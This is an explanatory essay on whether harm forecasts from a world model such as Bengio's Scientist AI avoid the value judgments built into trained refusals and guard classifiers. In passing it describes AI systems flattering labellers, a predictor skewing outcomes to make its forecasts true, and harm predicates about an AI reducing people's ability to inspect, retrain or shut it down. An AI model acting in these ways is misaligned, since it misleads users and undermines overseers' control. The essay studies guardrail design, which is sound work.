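# Do harm forecasts from a world model avoid the value judgments built into trained AI refusals?

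## How can an AI system decide that a request is too harmful to answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text in reply to almost anything a person types, but the companies that run them want them to refuse some requests. A chatbot should clearly refuse to give a recipe for a nerve agent. Many other requests are harder to judge because the same answer helps most of the people who ask for it but could help a few of them harm others or themselves.

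Today's systems mostly decide using examples and written rules that people have supplied. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues have proposed that a system instead forecast what would happen if it gave the answer, and refuse when harm looks too likely. Part of the appeal is that a forecast seems to be a matter of fact rather than someone's judgment about what is harmful.

### Labels, categories and forecasts

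A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. At that stage it has no particular habit of refusing requests. Developers add this habit by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. A paid worker, or another model that follows a written policy, labels each example with a verdict such as "harmful" or "safe", or marks which of two replies is better. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until it is likely to refuse requests that resemble those labeled "harmful". A refusal produced this way is called a trained refusal. Whatever the model learned from the labels is stored in its billions of parameters, and it does not look up the labels or the reasons behind them when a user makes a request.

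*ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models toward more constructive replies, describes training models to refuse as the traditional and most common approach to safety, and cites recent work that found such refusals shallow and brittle. Developers have already moved partly beyond a simple choice between answering and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 on written policies, then gave it a reward that rises with helpfulness and falls in proportion to the severity of anything unsafe in the output. The model can then give a partial answer to a borderline question, leaving out the dangerous details. This method still depends on people's judgments, which are now built into the policies and the severity scale.

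A misuse classifier is a separate model that runs alongside the chatbot. Its developers choose forbidden categories, such as weapons and self-harm, collect examples of each, and train the classifier to score how closely a request or an answer matches them. The system blocks the exchange if the score is above a set threshold. Although these scores often look like probabilities, a score of 0.9 for "self-harm" means that the text closely resembles what the labellers labelled as self-harm, not that there is a 90 percent chance that someone will get hurt.

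A harm estimate is meant to be the probability that a specified harmful event will follow if the system releases its answer. The system refuses when the estimate passes a threshold that somebody has set in advance. The harm predicate, usually written H, specifies the event as a statement that will turn out either true or false, such as "at least one person dies because of this answer". In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argued for making this kind of estimate afresh in every case, because tests before release are only spot checks and a system that passes them may still be dangerous. He also thought it impractical to have people label large numbers of situations to convey what a safety rule means. He proposed that the system instead learn to interpret the rule as written, and consider several readings where the wording is ambiguous. This would avoid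 the mass labeling, but somebody would still have to write the rule.

### Scientist AI

The best-known design along these lines is Scientist AI, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) outlines as two connected parts. A world model generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to assign a probability to any answer to any question.

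The system uses Bayesian reasoning, so it considers many theories at once and gives each a weight. A theory's weight before the data come in is its prior. Here the prior favours short theories, and ten extra bits of description make a theory about a thousand times less plausible. The weight after the data come in is the posterior, which is proportional to the prior multiplied by how well the theory predicted the data. To answer a question, the inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. Suppose two theories about a new drug are equally simple and fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a 2 percent chance of injury and the other implies 40 percent. The averaged estimate is 21 percent. An ordinary neural network could settle on either theory and report its estimate with full confidence, which is the failure that Bengio and his co-authors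 most want to avoid in a safety check.

LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system, explains in *The Case for Scientist AI* that the dataset records measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as facts. It records nearly everything else as a communication act, meaning that a certain person said a certain thing at a certain time. If a newspaper columnist calls a chemical dangerous, the dataset records that the columnist wrote this, and the predictor has to infer whether the chemical is dangerous. The predictor is therefore supposed to treat other people's opinions about harm as evidence about those people rather than as verdicts to copy.

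Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor without goals because they trace the gravest risks of advanced AI to agency, which their 2025 outline breaks down into intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness. Current general-purpose systems learn mainly by continuing human text and by producing answers that human labellers will like. Humans have goals, some of them harmful, so a model that imitates them may pick up goals nobody intended, and rewarding a model for pleasing people favours flattery over truth. A predictor with a stake in events would also make a poor judge of risk. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil who wants to be right about the World Cup, and so can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. The designers therefore require that training reward a prediction only for how well it accounts for a fixed set of data,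 never for the effects of releasing it.

Such a predictor can serve as a guardrail that blocks an answer or action, including one that another company's AI proposes. The 2025 version considers plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the output violates at least one of them, and rejects the output if that probability is too high. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) refined the test to compare how likely H is if the system releases its answer with how likely H is if the system withholds it.

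This approach is still mostly a design, though it has been tested in small simulations. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026, reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, with the guardrail as their first use. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested a guardrail on a toy agent. The version that used the averaged estimate prevented every death at strict thresholds but allowed frequent deaths at looser ones, so its safety depended heavily on where the threshold was set.

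### A question about painkillers

A user might make a mild request, such as asking for the largest dose of a common painkiller that an adult can safely take in a day. Most people who ask this have a headache, or a relative with one, and the packet gives the answer. But Unbound Medicine's *drug overdose*, an entry in a nursing reference, notes that overdoses may be unintentional or deliberate, and it includes non-narcotic pain relievers among the drugs involved. The figure that helps one user stay within the limit could also inform someone who intends to exceed it.

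A model with trained refusals answers or declines a request according to the most similar labelled examples. If the labellers treated questions about doses as ordinary health information, the user gets the dose limit. If they marked questions about "how much is too much" as signs of self-harm, the user may get the number of a crisis line instead. Either way, someone has already weighed the many people with headaches against the few in danger, perhaps in a few seconds and without thinking of it that way. A model with safe-completion training might give the limit but leave out what happens beyond it, if the policy ranks information about those effects as more severe than the limit itself.

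The difficulty for a misuse classifier is choosing a category for the request, which could fall under self-harm, drugs or medical advice. Medical advice may or may not be on the forbidden list. The classifier's developers must have decided where those categories end and how closely a request has to match a forbidden one to be blocked.

A system can instead forecast the harm of answering, as in an example from LawZero. A user submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance that this is true at 55 percent. Before releasing that number, the system estimates a 30 percent chance that the release would cause an outcome its designers have marked as harmful. It withholds the number and returns a symbol that means "no prediction".

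The same steps apply to the painkiller question. The statement becomes "an adult who takes this many tablets in a day will suffer no lasting injury", and the predictor gives it a very high probability. Whether the system answers then depends on how H is defined. If H is "the person asking dies of an overdose within a month", releasing the figure might barely change the probability of H, and might even lower it, since some people with headaches would otherwise guess the dose. The system therefore answers. If H is instead "someone uses this answer to plan an overdose", the probability is zero when the answer is withheld, because nobody can use it, and any release raises that probability. With a cautious threshold, the system refuses. The drug, the user and the predictor's information about pharmacology are the same in both cases.

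Unlike the labelled routes, this system didn't need anyone to tell it whether questions about painkillers are harmful or fine. It did need a harm, H, and a threshold, and neither came from the data. LawZero says of the toxin case that 30 percent is clearly much too high. Hardly anyone would disagree, but that is because of what people think of deadly toxins, and they might accept a 30 percent chance of an upset stomach.

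### Accuracy and freedom from value judgments

The case for forecasts starts from the idea that science describes what is and leaves aside what ought to be. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, takes this as its design principle, and gives the example that gravity pulls an apple down regardless of the moral character of the person asleep under the tree. Events can also show that a forecast was bad, whatever anyone's opinions. If a predictor gives a 1 percent chance to each of a thousand unrelated events and two hundred of them happen, it was badly wrong. But when two labellers disagree about whether something is "harmful", as they often do, no later event will show which of them was right.

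That contrast is slightly overstated. A labeller who marks a reply as harmful is usually also making a rough forecast about who might read it and what they might do, and events could in principle prove that forecast wrong. The label combines the forecast with a judgment of how bad the result would be, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. A better argument for the predictor is that it keeps them separate, with the forecast in the harm estimate and the judgment in H and the threshold, where people can read both and object.

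The opposing view is that someone must decide which events count as harmful before a model can forecast harm. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H "a normative decision" that humans should make, and say that they do not settle whether designers have chosen well. Fornasiere and colleagues describe human values as hard to specify and far from universally shared. The remaining dispute is over how much value judgment is left once H and the threshold are written down, and whether it is confined to those choices or also enters through the data and the predictor's interpretation of the words in H.

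Arguments about this often confuse whether the harm estimate is accurate with whether the refusal based on it is free of value judgments. The 2026 paper's claim of honesty concerns the first question. An honest predictor in Bengio and colleagues' sense is calibrated, so that things it calls 10 percent likely happen about a tenth of the time. Its answers depend only on its data, its prior and the family of models available to it, not on any preference about what the answers will cause. Such a predictor can still be mistaken when the data are thin or the prior is poor. The paper also limits its accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value, and says that the system is not guaranteed to arrive at moral truth.

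In the painkiller case, two companies could use the same flawless predictor with different versions of H, and one would answer the user while the other refused. More data or computing power would not bring them into agreement, because neither made a forecasting error. A company could also choose an H as factual as a count of deaths and still get wildly inaccurate estimates, because nobody has recorded what people do after a chatbot tells them a dose. Better records would help with that problem. Good calibration is therefore no evidence that a guardrail's refusals are free of value judgments, nor does the fact that somebody chose H show that the forecasts are wrong.

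## Whose judgments go into trained refusals and misuse classifiers?

One argument for forecasting harm is that labels turn the opinions of a few people into a system's standard for what is harmful. The people who assign labels, called raters, are not the only ones who shape them. Others write the policy, divide it into categories, choose which requests to label and decide which raters to follow when they disagree.

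### From a written policy to a label

OpenAI publishes the policy behind its models' behaviour in its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes to it, and dozens of people have written parts of it. Staff from several departments approve the final version, and many changes have come from public feedback. The goals listed at the start of the Model Spec include preventing serious harm and maintaining OpenAI's "license to operate".

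In one of the Spec's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply supplies the plan, and a reply that first asks the user to justify the venture ethically counts as a violation. Smoking kills millions of people every year, so a writer who cared only about deaths might have chosen differently. OpenAI gave more weight to the user's freedom to ask without being lectured. The company openly says that the meaning of "helpful and safe" comes from "inherently value-laden decision-making", and that making a model more intelligent would not settle the trade-offs. It also revises its choices. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced an update that reinforced the company's commitment to intellectual freedom while keeping guardrails against real harm.

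Developers of misuse classifiers, often called guard models, also need a list of categories. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists nine. Few people would object to the category for instructions on committing violence. The category of unethical acts is more open to dispute because it includes insults, stereotypes and other behaviour that is legal but "still considered unethical", and the report does not specify whose ethical standards apply. Another category covers false information about governments, historical events and public figures, so someone has to decide which accounts of history are false. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a guard model with more than 80 fine-grained risk types, under headings that include politically sensitive content and animal abuse. Llama Guard 4, Meta's guard model, uses a different list, which *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces.

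Some developers borrow such a list instead of writing their own. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) uses one called S-Eval because its developers thought a new standard could introduce biases of its own. *ConsisGuard* (2026) also follows S-Eval, and describes it as combining different countries' policies on language models. Developers who borrow the list therefore replace their own judgments with those of several governments and of whoever combined the policies.

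Developers next choose which requests to label. The Qwen team assembled 1.19 million examples, many of them written by language models from the category list and keywords such as "TNT". They paired "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" as a danger sign. If a kind of request fits no category, nobody generates unsafe examples of it, and the classifier is unlikely to learn to flag it. When the team doubled the share of safe examples, the classifier began to pass borderline requests that it had previously flagged. Their report later describes the opposite effect, so it is safer to conclude only that the mix of examples makes a difference. A developer can therefore make a classifier more or less cautious by changing that mix, without changing the policy.

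Some of the judgments come from raters, and there may be very few of them. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), six university students aged about 20 to 25 labelled the prompts that a group of filter models had classified with the least certainty. The researchers divided these prompts equally among the students, about 320 each. All six had first practised on the same 30 prompts, but after that a single student's sense of harm determined the label for each borderline prompt. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) also relied on six raters, all living in Germany, to identify anti-immigrant comments on TikTok. The researchers had not screened the raters for political orientation, and named this as a limitation.

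Language models increasingly do the labelling. The Qwen team had several of its own models label the data and vote, and the results closely matched a small set labelled by hand. In ConsisGuard, a larger "teacher" model writes explanations based on a written safety constitution, and the guard model learns from them. This removes most of the human raters, but *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) argues that model evaluators inherit the biases of the human-labelled data used to train them.

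Language models also disagree with one another. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five models label replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10 to 20 percent of the replies. Those models are now fairly old, and the dataset came without detailed guidelines, which may explain some of the disagreement. But models have also disagreed when given a written policy. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models of the time the complete Model Spec and asked whether various replies complied with it. Each pair of models agreed about 70 percent of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect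 agreement.

Zhang and colleagues built these cases to force a choice between two values, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher. But a policy matters most for borderline requests, and they traced much of the disagreement to different readings of the same wording. They also found principles in the Spec that contradict each other. In a random sample of their cases, all five OpenAI models they tested broke the Spec about 1 percent of the time. In the cases where those models' answers differed most, all five broke it about 5 percent of the time, which suggests that in some of these cases no reply could have satisfied every rule.

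### Who the raters are

Researchers knew before ChatGPT that labels depend on who assigns them. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate the same 15 social media posts, then asked about their beliefs. People who scored higher on a standard scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which is large for a study of attitudes. People who thought hate speech was harmful rated the same posts as more racist (0.53). A second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found weaker links in the same direction. Conservative raters in that study were also more likely to consider posts in African American English offensive. Black and white raters did not differ on those posts, contrary to what the researchers expected.

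Sap and colleagues then looked for traces of this in Perspective API, a widely used commercial system that scores text for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of everyone else. The difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the researchers called this part of their work a pilot. The result hints that a classifier's scores can reflect one group's outlook, and later work gives better evidence.

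Google researchers built the *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) to measure disagreement about chatbot safety. They had 123 Americans of varied age and ethnicity rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item. Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, including whether the conversation could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm and whether it promoted brands or celebrities. The researchers decided, without input from the raters, that a single "yes" would make the overall verdict "unsafe", so promoting a brand led to the same verdict as facilitating serious harm.

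Oesterling and colleagues later used the DICES ratings to work out what different groups objected to. For each group they fitted a short set of readable rules that reproduced most of its verdicts, then compared the rules. In one conversation the chatbot suggested something like tea for a cough. Raters with a college degree labelled this unsafe, apparently because they saw it as medical advice, while raters with a high school education or less labelled it safe. In another, a user insisted that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot talked kindly about the wonders of nature before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials considered the change of subject unsafe, while older raters were more inclined to accept it. In both cases the raters disagreed about what a chatbot should do for someone who is ill or mistaken, not about what it had written.

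*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that such differences reach the finished model. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each rated five chatbot replies on gender-related subjects for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives rated them higher for it than liberals did. These percentages probably describe the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale. The analysis also included country, but the researchers list no significant effect for it.

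They then fine-tuned separate copies of seven language models on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings produced text that was about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness was nearly 5 points higher in models trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and in models trained on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The groups supplied equal numbers of ratings, so the differences came from how people rated the text rather than from group size.

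These effects are modest. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of harmful posts about US elections, found generally small associations between raters' demographics and their labels. The strongest was between political ideology and labelling a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. Members of the same group also disagree a good deal. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity within each group ran from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is unanimity. A developer could balance the raters by sex, politics and ethnicity and still get different labels than another equally balanced group would give.

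### What a majority vote removes

When raters disagree, developers usually go with the majority. This filters out careless mistakes but also discards sincere minority judgments. Suppose one rater in five considers jokes about foreign accents harmful and always labels them that way, while the other four never do. If three raters picked at random judge a reply containing such a joke, it gets the label "harmful" only if at least two of them come from the objecting fifth. The chance of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10 percent.

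So around 90 of the replies are labeled "safe". The other ten look like mistakes because nearly identical replies have the opposite label, and a routine cleaning step may well remove them. Adding raters reduces the minority's influence further. With five raters per reply, the share labeled "unsafe" falls to about 6 percent. If the whole pool votes, it falls to zero, and the classifier learns nothing from the objectors even though they were perfectly consistent.

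Recording the share of votes for each label, instead of only the winning label, would preserve the 20 percent objection to each joke, which comes from the same fifth of raters every time. But replies with mild swearing might also average 20 percent, if every rater is unsure about them and marks one in five as harmful more or less at random. The developer can distinguish the two cases only by keeping track of who cast each vote.

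Oesterling and colleagues found something like this in real data when they compared each group's rules in DICES with rules fitted to the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the majority had labelled safe. The majority vote left out less of what the largest groups in the pool, such as women and people with a college degree, considered unsafe.

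How ratings are merged can matter more than who gives them. Ali and colleagues trained models on the same toxicity ratings merged in five ways, then measured how far each model's toxicity score fell below that of an untrained copy. Keeping every rating cut the score by 0.242, averaging the ratings cut it by 0.229, majority voting cut it by 0.158, and using only replies on which all raters agreed cut it by 0.039. Keeping every rating leaves more examples to train on, but this probably doesn't explain most of its lead over majority voting, because averaging did nearly as well with only one label per reply, the same number as majority voting. Switching from majority voting to keeping every rating made more than twice as much difference as switching from men's ratings to women's.

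GPT-4o-mini scored the results as "less toxic," and it agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time. A lower toxicity score doesn't show that the resulting model refuses the right things. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that the system counts a reply as unsafe if any group would. This protects people whom the vote would have ignored, but it can only make a system more cautious, so it would also block the advice about tea. Any choice of how many objectors it takes to block a reply is a value judgment.

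### Careless raters and expert labels

Much of this disagreement may come from careless or confused rating rather than from differences in values. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters for poor work, including some who had finished suspiciously fast and some who had given every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters had misunderstood the task and marked conversations as unsafe because the user had written something vile, even when the chatbot had responded well and the instructions asked only about the chatbot. Better instructions and quality checks would fix these problems. Oesterling and colleagues also seem to have included the 19 discarded raters, so some of what they found may be due to inattention.

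Correcting errors leaves sincere disagreements in place, and the two aren't always easy to tell apart. Someone who labels all 350 conversations "safe" may be lazy, or may think that words on a screen rarely hurt anyone. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from noise. Unclear wording causes a related problem. Some DICES raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a hateful remark, and the policy did not specify whether that response was good enough. A developer who adds a sentence to settle the question has to choose one of the answers. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule telling a model to "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Making that rule precise requires deciding whose idea of freedom to use.

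Another remedy is to ask experts. In DICES, a trust and safety specialist labelled each conversation and five others checked the label, so each conversation got a single expert label, whereas the crowd's ratings varied. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34 percent of the conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the crowd's vote was "safe" on 30 percent, and the reverse was true on only 4 percent. A model trained on the expert labels would therefore refuse much more than one trained on the crowd's.

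Whether the experts' judgments should prevail depends on the question. A chemist knows better than 104 members of the public whether a list of steps would produce a poison, and where they disagree with the chemist, they are mostly wrong. But expertise doesn't settle whether a chatbot may endorse a brand or should argue with someone who thinks the Earth is flat. The DICES experts were also the people who write rater guidelines and oversee safety evaluations at the company, so when they agree with its policy, they are partly agreeing with their own judgments. Using expert labels reduces the number of people whose values count, and it improves the labels mainly where the dispute was factual.

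### Guard models with different policies

Two accurate guard models can still disagree because their developers set out to catch different things. The Qwen team tested its classifier, Qwen3Guard, and several others on public benchmarks, which are sets of prompts that other teams labelled under other policies. It also used its own set of Chinese prompts on politically sensitive topics. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for text that reasonable policies might treat differently, and the operator can count it as unsafe (strict) or safe (lenient). The F1 scores below run up to 100 and fall when a classifier misses unsafe prompts or flags safe ones.

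| Guard model | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation | Qwen's political set |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | 89.4 | 72.1 | 17.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 91.4 | 68.8 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, lenient | 76.0 | 81.3 | 72.3 |

The Aegis benchmark has a strict policy, while OpenAI's is permissive. When Qwen3Guard is switched from its strict setting to its lenient one, the same model scores 15 points lower on Aegis and more than 12 points higher on OpenAI's benchmark, so which setting is more accurate depends on the benchmark's policy. The Qwen team suggests that part of the difference comes from attitudes to risk. Some developers let a doubtful prompt through and trust the chatbot to answer it well, while others block it.

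Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard score poorly in the political column, and no setting would close the gap. Most likely, their developers did not train them to look for what the Qwen team calls politically sensitive. Language is not the main reason, since they score 65.6 and 82.0 on another set of Chinese prompts. Someone who wants a chatbot to discuss politics freely might prefer the model that scored 17.8.

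Until recently, changing what a classifier looked for meant relabelling the data and retraining the classifier. Newer classifiers take the policy as an input each time they run. In 2025 OpenAI released two of these, called gpt-oss-safeguard, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download (*Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, 2026). In the setup CourtGuard describes for the smaller model, the operator puts the written policy in one part of the prompt and the text to judge in another, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before giving a verdict. In the painkiller case, a pharmacy's policy could allow questions about maximum doses and a teenage crisis service's policy could forbid them, and both could use the same classifier without any new labels.

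This ability is still unusual. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found only four that could sort prompts into risk categories supplied by the user. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard keeps its original categories even when an operator gives it a new policy. Using a custom policy seems to help. In *SafePro* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, gpt-oss-safeguard with a custom policy beat Qwen3Guard by a wide margin at spotting unsafe instructions. General-purpose models prompted to act as judges did much better than either, so an operator may not need a specialised classifier.

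A classifier of this kind shares much of the forecasting proposal's appeal because its policy is written in a document that people can read, dispute and rewrite. It makes no forecast, though some newer systems list likely consequences before they classify. Anyone who argues for forecasts because they separate values from facts should compare them with these classifiers as well as older ones.

Someone still has to write a policy that is supplied at run time. For SingGuard, the operator does this and can adapt the rules to a product or a region's requirements. The model then has to interpret the policy, and its understanding of "offensive" or "dangerous" depends on its earlier training, including any labels used there. The three judges who shared one Model Spec disagreed on about 30 percent of replies, which shows how much room a written policy leaves for interpretation. The ConsisGuard team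 warns that an incomplete or ambiguous policy may still lead to failures.

Even a perfectly clear policy can be impossible to enforce without mistakes. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a language model that could produce any text, a guard can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the policy. A list of banned phrases meets that condition. A ban on any program that would do something harmful when run does not, at least in the idealised form they analyse, and a guard that never let such a program through would also have to block infinitely many harmless ones. The proof doesn't show how often mistakes happen in practice, and a good guard could make very few. But policy writers still have to choose between blocking too much and letting too much through, and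 Amer and colleagues think they should say openly which they chose. Whoever sets the threshold on a harm forecast has to make the same choice.

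## Where does the definition of harm enter a forecast of harm?

People can read the policy behind a misuse classifier, but a harm estimate is a single number. Someone who sees only that a system put the risk of an answer at 3 percent could mistake the whole figure for a finding about the world. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* sets out the calculation in enough detail to show which part comes from data and which part somebody has to supply.

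### From data to a posterior

In the paper's simplest case, an agent is in some state, takes an action and ends up in a new state. For a chatbot, the state might be the conversation so far and the user's circumstances, the action would be releasing a particular answer, and the new state would be whatever happens to the user afterwards. A theory, written τ, gives a probability for every new state that could follow every action. The data, D, are a record of n past cases, z₁ to zₙ. When the cases are independent of one another, Bayes' rule gives each theory the weight

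P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(z₁ | τ) × … × P(zₙ | τ)

P(τ) is the theory's prior, and each further factor is the probability the theory assigned to one recorded case. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the weights must be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose two theories start out with equal weight. One implies that 1 percent of users who get a certain answer will injure themselves, and the other implies 5 percent. In 100 recorded cases, two users injured themselves. That record is about 2.3 times as likely under the 1 percent theory as under the 5 percent theory, so their weights become roughly 70 and 30 percent, and the averaged risk for the next user is about 2.2 percent. This arithmetic doesn't depend on injuries being bad, and the same numbers would give the same result for a harmless event such as sneezing.

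### Outcomes and what counts as harm

Harm comes in through the harm predicate, H, which equals 1 if it turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* takes no position on what H should be, although other researchers had proposed ways of quantifying harm. For any one theory, the probability of harm is then

P(H = 1 | s, a, τ) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, τ) × P(H = 1 | s′)

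where s is the current state, a is the action, and the sum runs over every possible new state s′. (The published formula also includes the agent's reward, which makes no difference here.) In words, the system takes each possible outcome, multiplies the probability of that outcome by the probability that it counts as harm, and adds up the results. It then averages over the theories or, for more caution, uses a pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

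The system can learn the probability of each outcome from data, because that probability depends on the theory. The probability that an outcome counts as harm is a specification, and in the basic version of the formula it is the same for every theory. This division follows an earlier proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues for AI with safety guarantees, which separates the world model from the safety specification.

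Here is the formula applied to an answer with three possible outcomes. The last three columns show how much each outcome counts under three specifications.

| Outcome | Probability | Only death counts | Both count fully | Minor injury counts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | 0.970 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor injury | 0.025 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Death | 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Harm estimate** | | **0.005** | **0.030** | **0.0125** |

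If the system refuses whenever the estimate is above 0.01, it releases the answer when only death counts as harm and refuses under the other two specifications, even though the forecast of what will happen to the user is the same in all three columns. With these outcome probabilities, the decision changes when a minor injury counts for more than 0.2, and no study of what happens to users could establish whether a minor injury should count for that much.

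Better data can still change the decision. Suppose a larger study finds that minor injuries follow only 1.5 percent of the time. The three estimates become 0.005, 0.020 and 0.0095, so a designer who counts minor injury at 0.3 now releases the answer, while one who counts it fully still refuses. All three designers would release it if minor injuries were rarer than 0.5 percent, and all three would refuse if deaths alone passed 1 percent. The choice of H therefore matters most for borderline requests.

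The 0.3 in the last column could mean two different things, and the formula gives 0.0125 either way. H may be "the user needs a doctor", with no record of who saw one, and about three in ten minor injuries may be that serious. In that case 0.0125 is an ordinary forecast, and medical records could later show that it was wrong. But a designer might also choose 0.3 to express how much a minor injury matters compared with a death. Then 0.0125 isn't the probability of any event, so nobody could check whether it is calibrated.

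### Where the specification can come from

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* allows for two alternatives to writing the specification by hand. The recorded state of each past case can include whether harm occurred, and the system learns to predict this along with everything else. Or a language model that encodes "human preferences or constraints" can generate the specification, though the paper warns that it may do so unreliably.

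Because harm can be recorded, the paper can state in its introduction that the developer need not write down a safety constraint. It instead requires some process that produces information about harm, and leaves the construction of that process to future work. This complicates the division between learning about the world and specifying harm, because the system would now learn both from data. But whoever marks the cases has to decide what to mark, much as a rater does, and a language model's notion of harm likewise depends on its training. Both options keep a specification of harm in the formula and make it harder to find out who chose it.

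Robotics has long used a similar separation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes an AI system by its dynamics, or how its situation changes after each action, and by a safe set of permitted situations and actions. The paper notes that in practice nobody fully knows either, so a guardrail has to approximate both. Current guardrails for AI agents can have the same structure. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), the world model receives the safety constraints as an input, along with the agent's situation and proposed action.

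*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* stipulates what counts as harm (H) in its toy experiment, which makes the definition unambiguous. An agent chooses among ten options with unknown average payoffs, for up to 25 turns. If a payoff exceeds a certain threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, and the paper defines this explosion as harm. The threshold is roughly the average payoff of the best option, so pursuing high payoffs is dangerous. This imitates a company whose profits conflict with safety.

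The agent has to learn the payoffs from experience, but the researchers give it the definition of an explosion. Payoffs vary around each option's average with a standard deviation of 1. If an option averages 3 and the game explodes when a payoff exceeds 5, the chance of harm is about 2.3 percent. Had the researchers set the explosion level at 6, the chance would be about 0.13 percent. Even perfect knowledge of the payoffs would not determine which level to use.

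### An event fixed by the designers

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to the system's designer and prove their safety result for whatever event the designer supplies. The event must have a definite truth value, as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" does. "Red is the best color" would first have to be turned into a statement about who prefers red.

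The result concerns the risk that training will accidentally produce a dangerous predictor. Training starts from random settings and could end with many different predictors, some of which would underestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of H by more than a limit that the designer also sets. They then show that

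chance that training gives a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when the possible untrained predictors are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in every group, and training can make dangerous predictors at most 100 times as common, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most 1 in 10,000. The proof is a few lines of algebra and doesn't use the content of H.

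Because of this generality, the theorem does not constrain the designer's choice of H. A designer could define H as an earthquake in Chile next year. Chatbot answers don't affect earthquakes, so no predictor would count as dangerous, the bound would hold trivially, and the guardrail would release everything. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is empty when the system's outputs cannot influence H. They also argue that C and R, whose sizes depend on H, should be small for realistic threats, but they do not calculate either one for any threat.

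Their examples of H leave much for the designer to define. In one, the system has taken actions that "meaningfully reduce" people's ability to inspect it, retrain it or shut it down. In another, it has concentrated resources in the hands of one actor beyond a specified threshold. A third is severe mental-health harm to N users who were healthy at the start. Before a system could estimate the probability of the third event, somebody would have to choose N and decide which conditions count as severe.

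### Does H have to be right?

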